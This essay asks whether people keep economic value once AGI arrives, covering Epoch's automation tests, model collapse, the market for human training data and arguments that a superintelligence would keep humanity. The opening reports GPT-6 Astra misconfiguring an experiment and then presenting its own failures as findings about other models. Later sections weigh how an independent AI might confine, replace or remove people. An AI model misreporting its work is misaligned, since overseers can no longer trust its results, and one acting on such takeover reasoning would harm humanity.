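Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the standards Epoch sets for its employees, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

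*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which included newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious problem for an AI that has to choose among many ideas, because it could generate or receive a good one and then discard it.

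These results are consistent with the mathematical ones. A proof checker can reject a bad first attempt without anyone understanding why it is bad, so an agent can try again thousands of times. GPT-6 Astra had no similar check to show that the missing answers were its own mistake. An agent that stops at its first idea needs either an easy test that makes it try again or someone who can see that the idea is poor.

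### Exploration that still favours people

People are therefore most valuable in searches where each attempt is expensive and the result can't be scored automatically. Suppose an AI research run uses 3,000 hours of chip time at $3 an hour, or $9,000, and has a 5 percent chance of producing a method worth $200,000. The run returns $10,000 on average, only $1,000 more than it costs. If a researcher who earns $50,000 a year spends a week choosing better experiments and raises the chance to 10 percent, the average return rises to $20,000. That increase is about ten times the researcher's pay for the week.

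Most of the gain in this example could come from the researcher's ordinary competence, such as stopping a bad run early or noticing a faulty experiment, rather than from unusual ideas. Competence can justify a good salary now, but better AI would remove that advantage. By definition, AGI could choose experiments as well as the researcher does, so the week's work would add nothing unless the researcher also contributed an idea the AI was unlikely to have.

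It is uncertain how fast that will happen, but AI already does some of the work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now automates part of that work. In November, Fable 5.2 met an average of 82 percent of Epoch's standards, compared with 65 percent for the best models in the October test. Epoch considers even a high score a failure if a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, so demand for human reviewers could stay high until shortly before the AI's work no longer needs review.

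Humans could keep an advantage in variety for longer than in competence, because models don't necessarily become more different from one another as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. If future models all learned from much the same material and judged ideas in much the same way, they might share a blind spot that no amount of computing would remove. A person without that blind spot could find something very valuable that the models had missed.

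Such a person would still need a way to show that their idea was good. In mathematics, a machine can check a stranger's suggestion almost for free, so a buyer could offer a prize to anyone in the world and pay only for success. That would reward unusual people without employing them, and most entrants would earn nothing. In fields where checking takes months, the buyer would have to choose whose ideas to test, and would probably choose people with a record of good ones. Unknown people with strange ideas would find it hardest to get their ideas tested, and the diversity argument depends most on those people being paid.

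Some searches have no correct answer, such as a novelist's or comedian's search for something people will enjoy. The evidence that AIs produce similar ideas is most relevant here, because readers may tire of the repetition long before a computer could detect a problem. But readers judge the finished work, so an AI could test its drafts on them and keep whatever they liked. Human writers would keep an advantage if they could predict what readers will want before anyone has tested it, or if readers cared that a person wrote the book.

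## Selling human-made data to train AI

AI companies already pay for the variety in human-made data, because models learn from examples and people supply many of the best ones. The companies can also use synthetic data, which is produced by another model and is cheaper. If synthetic data could replace human data completely, they would have no need to buy data from people. However, a model trained on another model's output tends to lose rare patterns in the original data, which is the best-known reason to doubt that synthetic data can be a complete replacement.

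### How rare things disappear

Suppose an archive contains 1,000 recipes, two of which use sorrel, a sour leaf. A model learns from the archive and writes 1,000 new recipes, and the next model learns only from those. Even if the first model reproduces the proportions perfectly, giving each new recipe a 0.2 percent chance of using sorrel, the number that do depends on luck. The chance that none does is 0.998^1000, or about 14 percent. If none does, the next model has no sorrel recipes to learn from and can't bring the ingredient back.

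Sorrel could also become more common by luck, but once no recipe includes it, it can't return. If each new model learns only from the last one's recipes, sorrel has about a 54 percent chance of being gone after five rounds and about a 71 percent chance after ten. An ingredient in 500 of the recipes would almost certainly survive all ten.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and called the process model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They then tested each model on real articles and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step. The model trained on real text scored 34, and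 training on generated text made the score 20 to 28 points worse. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by writing about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When Shumailov and colleagues put a random tenth of the original text back into each round of training, the models got only slightly worse. The researchers still predicted that data from genuine human interactions would become more valuable as AI text spread across the internet.

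### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that such experiments mostly throw away the old data after each round, which AI companies have no reason to do. If the archive keeps its 1,000 original recipes and adds 1,000 new ones each round, it holds 11,000 after ten rounds, and at least two of them still use sorrel.

One experiment tested this with small language models trained on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones as training data for the next model, errors rose each round. When the new stories were added to the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. Replacing the earlier stories with a larger number of new ones slowed the rise in errors but didn't stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment's "real" data was also machine-made.

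A simple mathematical model shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose the first round of training, on the original data, gives an error of 1. If each round replaces the data, each later round adds another 1, so the error after ten rounds is 10. If the data accumulate, each new round's mistakes are a smaller share of the data, and the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never passes 1.65.

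A model can lose rare details even when its average error is low. In an experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the old pictures in the training data greatly slowed the decline in quality, but the generated faces no longer had glasses or accessories.

Later papers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. If a model's error rises from 1 to 1.2 and stays there, the model has collapsed under a definition that counts any increase, but not under one that requires error to grow without limit. This may be partly why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, while Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophe unlikely because companies will keep using real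 data alongside synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to disappear, but can't predict how much or how quickly.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, even if the original data are kept. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) still describes the field in much the same way. Researchers broadly agree that discarding the original data does harm and that keeping them usually prevents a general failure, but they have not settled how well models retain rare things in the data.

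This gives AI companies a strong reason to keep old human text, but storing it costs very little and earns nobody a wage. An archive preserves the variety of the past, but fresh data would still be useful. In simulations in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), repeated training improved the results, even with synthetic data, when the amount of real data kept growing.

### Making human text go further

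Synthetic data work best as a supplement. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on mixtures of web and synthetic text. With plenty of data, models trained on two-thirds web text and one-third AI-rewritten web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on ordinary web text, and training only on AI-written textbooks was clearly worse.

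AI can nevertheless expand a small amount of human writing into a whole training set. *It's All Training* (2026) used AI to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles, containing about 80 million tokens (words or pieces of words), into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Small models trained on this data performed about as well as models of similar size trained on far more text, but did worse on tests of broad knowledge from the web. The method relied on articles written by volunteers but did not require paying them.

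Using several different models can also slow collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then repeatedly pooled the models' output and trained them on it. A single model did best at first, but over ten rounds a group of four had the lowest average perplexity. Adding 10 percent real text in each round also helped, though less than having several models. If this holds for large models, a company that runs several different models could buy less human data.

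### What AI companies pay

The recruitment company Mercor finds professionals to train and test AI models. It raised money at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, and its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models, according to a financial document seen by the news site The Information. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese account of that report, adds that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the people who do the work.

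In the company statement *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor co-founder Foody (2026) describes a network of more than five million experts. But only about 30,000 work through Mercor in a given week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). If about 30,000 people a week shared two-thirds of $614 million (about $410 million) over six months, they each earned an average of roughly $525 a week.

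Rates vary greatly by field. The table gives advertised rates, which may be higher than what people receive. The rates for attorneys, physicists and software engineers come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The copywriting rate comes from 凤凰网, and the others come from two pages on the job board AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert* and *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*.

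| Work | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 |
| Mineral exploration geophysicist | $80 to $90 |
| Copywriter | from $45 |
| Median of 3,262 advertised rates | $50 |

At $50 an hour, $525 is about ten and a half hours' work, so this is a part-time job for the average person. Pay also differs within a field. In law, medicine and finance, one company advertised $300 an hour and another $24, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

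These rates partly reflect what people could earn elsewhere. An attorney whose clients pay $400 an hour has little reason to train AI for $100, whatever the training data are worth. People with worse alternatives accept less. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates among the workers. 凤凰网 interviewed a worker it calls Katya, who took a job with Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers it had been cancelled.

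Demand seems to be moving towards expertise. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, PYMNTS reports. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, though his company, Mercor, profits if customers believe this. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 public AI tests covered only 924 of 18,797 tasks in American jobs. Companies might still buy many kinds of expertise to cover the rest, but the finding doesn't show how many people they would need for each kind, and a few dozen geophysicists might be enough to write a good test of geophysics.

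Companies also pay for existing text, but the money often doesn't go to the people who wrote it. In 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. In 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Under that ruling, a company that buys one copy of a book owes the author nothing more for training on it, although other courts may disagree.

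### Automatic tests and simulated workplaces

Companies need less human judgement where a computer can check the work. A model learning to program can run its code to test whether it works, so it can learn from millions of attempts without a person grading them. A computer can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement this way. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define what good work looks like. Katya and her colleagues wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal.

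A list of grading criteria can replace much later human work. Suppose an attorney spends five hours, at $400 an hour, writing a legal problem and a list of criteria for grading the answers. A model then attempts the problem 100,000 times, and another AI grades each attempt against the list. The attorney's work costs $2,000, or 2 cents per attempt. Having attorneys grade the attempts, at six minutes each, would cost $4 million. The list will contain mistakes, and models may learn to satisfy the criteria without doing good work, so attorneys may have to revise it. But revising it takes far less of their time than grading every answer.

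Simulated workplaces save human labour in a similar way. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for some tasks, according to 茄子. For now, people have to build them and decide what counts as success. Software engineers still earn up to $120 an hour, even though code is among the easiest things to check automatically.

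Mercor expects to pay people a smaller share of its revenue. According to 茄子, its gross margin was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company projects 56 percent by 2030. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, so at the projected margin contractors would receive at most 44 percent of revenue, compared with about two-thirds now. They could still earn more in total if revenue grew fast enough.

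### Why valuable knowledge may earn little

A person who sells an idea to an AI company can earn far less than the idea is worth, because the company needs to pay for it only once and can then keep using it. Suppose a machinist knows a way of setting up a lathe that would save factories a total of $10 million a year. An AI company pays the machinist $60 an hour for ten hours to explain it, and every factory then gets the method from the company's model. The machinist earns $600.

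If thirty machinists know a method that an AI company wants to train on, the company needs only one of them, and competition will keep the price close to the ordinary hourly rate. A machinist who is the only one to know it could ask for much more, but would have to persuade the company that the method is valuable. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge an idea without learning it, and then no longer needs to buy it. A patent or a contract promising royalties can help, but much useful knowledge consists of small habits and judgements that nobody could patent.

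Some suppliers receive a single payment. AITraining.jobs' advertisement *Record Videos at Home for AI* offers $70 for a set of short home videos, which a company could use to train any number of models. Other suppliers, such as ChatGPT users, receive nothing. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has people read users' prompts to improve its models. Those users supply new and varied questions every day, and many of them pay OpenAI to use ChatGPT. A company that already has access to data has little reason to pay the source, as with genetic data in public databases.

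To keep earning, a person has to keep producing something the models don't yet have. To cover the subsistence cost used earlier, $15,000 a year, the machinist would need to sell 25 such explanations every year. People who learn new things at work might manage this, but they would learn less if AI took over their jobs.

### The market after AGI

Most of this market exists because AI can't yet do certain work as well as people. Companies pay attorneys to write legal tests because models aren't yet good enough at law to write them well. AGI could by definition write them at least as well as attorneys, so buyers would pay people only for data that differed from what machines could produce. The supply of people would also grow, and an attorney who had lost all other work would accept far less than $400 an hour, as would everyone else in that position.

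Model collapse won't necessarily preserve demand for human-made data. It happens when models train too much on their own output and too little on other data, which doesn't have to come from people. An AI can correct its mistakes about weather, chemistry or mathematics by taking measurements, running experiments or checking proofs. But people are the only source of fresh data about people, such as what makes them laugh or how a new medicine makes them feel.

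Companies that serve human customers would still want such data after AGI, and this part of the market best supports the diversity argument. But a small sample is enough to answer many questions. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people will usually estimate the share who like a product to within about 3 percentage points, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Studying small groups takes larger samples, and tastes change, so companies would have to keep asking. They could also learn a lot for free by watching what customers buy, just as OpenAI learns from its users' prompts.

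Payments for human-made data would have to grow enormously to support many people. Mercor has annual revenue of $2 billion and pays about two-thirds of it, or $1.3 billion, to contractors. That would cover subsistence for about 89,000 people. A market a hundred times as large would support about nine million, or roughly one person in 900 worldwide.

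## Proposals that a superintelligence would keep people for their variety

AI companies buy human-made data mainly to serve human customers. A superintelligence that acted for itself might have no customers, but several people have suggested that it would still keep humanity because it would gain something from human variety. People would then have economic value even if they earned no wage.

### Musk's curious AI

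Elon Musk made the best-known proposal when he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023. He wanted its AI to be as curious and truthful as possible because, he argued, a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

Musk explained his reasoning more fully in a February 2026 interview with Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that an AI with this mission would want more intelligence to exist, and more types of it. It would also want to see what becomes of humanity. He said that eliminating people would free only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and that the AI would lose the information humanity contains. Musk called this a probability, not a certainty, and he doesn't expect people to control such an AI. When Patel pointed out that people also try to understand the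 universe but don't help chimpanzees to spread, Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees instead of exterminating them.

Musk is probably right that keeping people would eventually take few of an AI's resources. Only about one part in two billion of the sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. An AI would give up much more while its factories were still on Earth and competing with people for land and electricity.

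He also argues that humanity has a higher marginal value than another robot. One more robot adds little to billions of similar robots, just as one more plant adds little to a search through millions of species, whereas humanity is the only one of its kind. But this is a reason to keep some people, not eight billion, and the robots don't have to be similar. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* why an AI that found identical robots dull wouldn't make them different. He adds that being more interesting than rocks isn't enough, because the AI could compare people with anything else it might make from the same resources. A wish to understand where humanity will go could even count against people, since the AI could answer that question most easily by stopping humanity from going anywhere.

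Being interesting to an AI can also be dangerous. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity miserable as a control group for the other half. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments once they found out.

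Alexander also doubts that anyone could train an AI to have the right kind of curiosity. Suppose the AI learned to judge how interesting something is by how much data it takes to describe it exactly. A page of 2,000 random letters takes about 9,400 bits, while a good compression program can store a page of English prose in less than half that. This AI would correctly prefer people to moon rocks during its training, but it would prefer random noise to people.

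A superintelligence might not have a drive to seek fascination. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chess programs win without the dedication that human players need, and an AI could likewise investigate the world without feeling fascinated by it. If it did seek fascination, they expect it could build minds more fascinating than human ones.

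### People as a backup for machines

Vernor Vinge suggested that people could serve as a backup, able to rebuild advanced AI if all the machines disappeared. He made the suggestion in an interview with the economist James Miller for Miller's book *Singularity Rising* (2012). Vinge also feared that society relied too heavily on semiconductors, which an electromagnetic pulse could disable, according to *Vernor Vinge on semiconductors as a "single point of failure"* (2006).

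The argument for keeping people as a backup is stronger if an AI's copies share a weakness. Suppose an AI keeps copies of itself at five sites, each with a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in a given century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance of an event that disables the type of chip they all use, the total risk is slightly more than one in 1,000, and adding a sixth site hardly reduces it. People might survive such an event because they don't run on chips.

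A sixth site with different hardware might survive as well, and could start work at once. Vacuum tubes, for example, withstand electromagnetic pulses better than modern chips do. People who had relied on AI for food and power for generations might not survive its collapse, or might decide not to rebuild it. If they did rebuild it, they would probably give the new AI different aims. The new AI would then be of little use to the old one, unless the old one valued the existence of machine intelligence in general or had left instructions that people were willing to follow.

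Vinge gave Miller another reason an AI might keep people. He compared life to a computer program made of many small routines that call one another, in which it is very hard to remove every dependency. An AI that got rid of people might discover too late that it had needed them, perhaps to repair an unusual part in a power station. This is a good reason for an AI to be cautious, especially at first. But it could look for hidden dependencies while people were still around to fix its mistakes, for instance by running an isolated power station and chip factory without human help for ten years.

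### People as a test of an AI's models

A March 2026 blog post, *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, proposes that people are useful because they are hard to predict. Any AI has to simplify the world to model it, so some of its predictions will be wrong, and it needs to know which. Data it generates from its own models can't reveal what those models leave out, but people can, because they invent new goals and break old habits.

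Suppose an AI makes 1,000 predictions about people, each with 80 percent confidence. About 800 should come true. If only 650 do, the AI has learned that it is overconfident, and it may find out why by studying the 350 failures.

However, human unpredictability is useful to an AI only if it exposes errors that affect something the AI cares about. A fair coin is unpredictable, but an AI that already gives heads a 50 percent chance learns nothing from another toss. Errors about people matter greatly to an AI that lives among them, but it would no longer need to predict people if it got rid of them. It could test its more general reasoning on weather, chemistry, animals or other AIs.

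The post acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can simulate people accurately at negligible cost, and that people's value as a test may decline as simulations improve. Even without simulations, the AI might need only a modest sample of people. It might also learn the most by putting them in situations that nobody would choose.

### Could designed minds be more varied?

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* replies that a superintelligence could get more variety, for less energy, from AI minds of its own design. Whether it would save energy depends on whether one counts only the brain or everything a person needs. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip uses up to 700. But a person also needs a body, a home, transport and farmland, and average energy use per person worldwide is more than 2,000 watts. A large AI model needs several chips, though it can handle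 many requests at once. Machines may therefore already use less energy than people for some kinds of thinking, and a superintelligence could presumably improve them.

It is less clear that designed minds would be more varied. Today's language models often make the same mistakes and suggest the same ideas, and researchers who built varied programs had to decide in advance which differences to reward. A designer can't reward a difference it hasn't thought of. Evolution and human culture had no designer, so the variety they produced wasn't limited in this way. It came partly from populations being separated for thousands of years while each faced different problems.

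But today's models are alike largely because companies train them on similar material to please similar customers. An AI could instead produce variety the way evolution and culture do, by starting many populations of simple minds in different surroundings and leaving them alone.

The computing power needed would be enormous but perhaps achievable. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. Running that many artificial minds for 40 years each, at 10^18 calculations per second (the upper estimate for a human brain given earlier), would take about 10^38 calculations. A computer system with a hundred times the capacity of all living human brains could do this in about five years. Nobody knows how to create such minds or suitable worlds for them, and what they produced might be worthless.

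Even if it worked, it would produce a different history from the human one. That difference would matter to an AI that wanted to know what these particular people will do next, which is closer to what Musk has in mind, but not to one that wanted whichever minds discovered the most. The reply about designed minds is therefore stronger against the claim that people are useful explorers than against the claim that they are interesting in themselves.

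*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* also argues that being useful isn't enough, because people would have to be the best way for the AI to achieve one of its aims. Strictly, they would only have to be a better use of resources than whatever would replace them. Suppose an AI has enough resources for a million projects of equal size and picks the most interesting. Keeping humanity could rank 900,000th and people would still survive, but they wouldn't if the AI could think of a million better projects. Abundant resources therefore help people only if the AI runs out of better ideas first, and an AI that was good at designing minds might never run out.

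The reply depends on the AI being able to design whatever minds it wants, build the machines to run them and do without people in the meantime. If Vinge is right about dependencies, or the blog post is right about prediction, the AI could not do all of this. An AI could be far better than people at science and still need them to run its power stations, which would give it good reason to keep them. The proposals are most convincing while the AI still needs people. They are weaker in the long run, because each describes a limit that the AI would have an incentive to overcome.

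### Dependence between species

Another argument comes from biology, where a species often leaves a weaker one alone because the weaker one is useful to it. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young. The monkeys seem to make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents, and they tolerate the wolves, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. People could destroy most of the world's honeybees but protect them instead, because bees pollinate crops. By analogy, an AI might find people too useful to harm.

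Some writers suggest deliberately strengthening the relationship between the AI and people. If the AI supplied people with food, comfort and security, they would want to keep its machines running, and they could improvise repairs in an emergency.

Defenders of the analogy add that greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to destroy them. This is true, but it would also make people easier to replace. Wolves can't make a substitute for monkeys, but farmers would worry less about bees if a cheap machine could pollinate their orchards. An AI that relied on human repair crews would likewise have a strong reason to develop robots that could do the job. The AI could therefore stop needing people long before they stopped needing it.

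Bees also show how narrow this kind of protection can be. Almond growers in California rent honeybee hives, but the money goes to the beekeepers. Many wild bees get much less attention, and some species are in decline.

### The treatment of farmed animals

Even if people were the best source of something an AI wanted, they might not live well. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the supplement, compares them with farmed chickens. Farms keep hens because they are the cheapest way to make eggs, but often keep them in terrible conditions because that costs less per egg. Farmers have also bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat, and some now have such large breasts that they can't walk.

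More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people want their eggs and meat. If that demand fell, the number of chickens could fall too, as the number of workhorses did. Startups are already trying to make beef without cows, and according to the supplement, there will probably be far fewer cows if they succeed. Usefulness also doesn't protect every member of a species. Hatcheries kill most male chicks of egg-laying breeds soon after they hatch, because these chicks will never lay eggs and would grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Usefulness doesn't bring freedom either, since even farmers who know their cattle individually decide which ones mate.

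A defender of the diversity argument could reply that a hen can lay eggs in a cage, but people need freedom to think of anything new. Even if so, the AI would still compare costs. Suppose a free person costs $15,000 a year to support and makes ten useful discoveries, while a confined person costs $5,000 and makes five. For $15,000, the AI could get ten discoveries from one free person or fifteen from three confined people. At these costs, freedom would be worth paying for only if a free person made more than three times as many discoveries as a confined one. That is plausible for a novelist, but less so for someone whose job is to report how food tastes.

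Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would live well under a superintelligence only if it cared about them at least a little. Similarly, conditions on chicken farms usually improve because some people care about the hens as well as the price of eggs, and put pressure on the farms. A preference for truth, beauty or symmetry wouldn't be enough, because the AI could satisfy it better by changing, confining or replacing people.

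### Why people don't trade with ants

A common objection to the idea that a superintelligence would trade with humanity is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks in walls, so a lack of useful work doesn't explain why people don't trade with them.

A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar, and Grace guesses that they would work for $5. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass. The crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria each day probably weigh less than that, so the colony could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

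According to Grace, this trade doesn't happen because people can't tell ants what they want or promise them something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement. If people could make ants understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey, both sides would gain.

People and AI can already communicate, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. An AI might have ideas no person could understand, but simple agreements need only simple ideas. Even people with no useful skills could offer to move out of the way. But Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything people can. At some point people will be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. That may happen well after AI becomes powerful, and until then people might find many small jobs to do.

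An AI that paid people to move out of its way would pay no more than it would cost to remove them by force, including the risk that they fought back. Similarly, if an exterminator charges $150 to remove an ants' nest, the homeowner won't spend more than $150 on honey to lure the ants away. The cost of removing people would fall as the AI became stronger. The payment also wouldn't depend on people's variety, since a million identical people would be just as much in the way.

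Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain by trading rather than leaving each other alone, but a much stronger side has other options. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that gains from trade protect people only if AIs lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate them and trade with better partners instead.

### Who controls the AI

If people own the AI and it obeys them, the owners will pay for human variety only where it is better than a cheap machine substitute or where they want a person for that person's own sake, whether or not the AI finds humanity interesting. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that automation could move ever more wealth and power to the owners. Everyone else might then depend on taxes or charity, but the owners could at least order the AI to look after people, whether or not they were useful. Obedience also makes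 mistakes easier to correct. Alexander points out that Musk could tell an obedient AI to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but he would have no such control over an AI whose only aim was curiosity.

If the AI is independent but cares about people, people don't need the diversity argument to survive. Musk seems to rely partly on the AI caring, since he told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. An AI that cared about each person would try to support all eight billion, but one that cared about humanity as a species might be satisfied with a few million people in a reserve.

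Musk's example of chimpanzees is closer to the reserve, and chimpanzees remain endangered despite their protected areas. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also from the supplement, argues that the wish to conserve nature is a selective accident of human psychology. People give pandas far more help than giant earwigs. Many people would also gladly alter parasites that eat their hosts alive, so that the hosts felt less pain. An AI with a similar wish might keep people but remove their loneliness or music. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that an AI would have such a wish. Language models learn from human writing, in which the wish is common, so they might acquire some version of it, but nobody can yet tell how a far more capable model would act on it.

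An independent AI that didn't care about people would keep them only while doing so was worth more to it than any other use of the same resources, or while removing them would do it more harm than good. It could remove them without being hostile, just as people have wiped out many rainforest species by clearing land for farms.

In Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, the economist Robin Hanson suggests protecting people through laws that both they and AIs have an interest in upholding, so that AIs respect human property whatever their aims, even if they are indifferent to people. Young people could band together and take the savings of the retired, but they don't, and AIs might likewise leave a retired humanity its property. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept a claim to 1 percent of its income, their income would be ten times what it is today.

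This arrangement pays people for what they own, so it would work equally well if they were all alike. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that it would be enough, because AIs much smarter than people could legally acquire nearly all their property by talking them into a series of bad trades or selling them something addictive.
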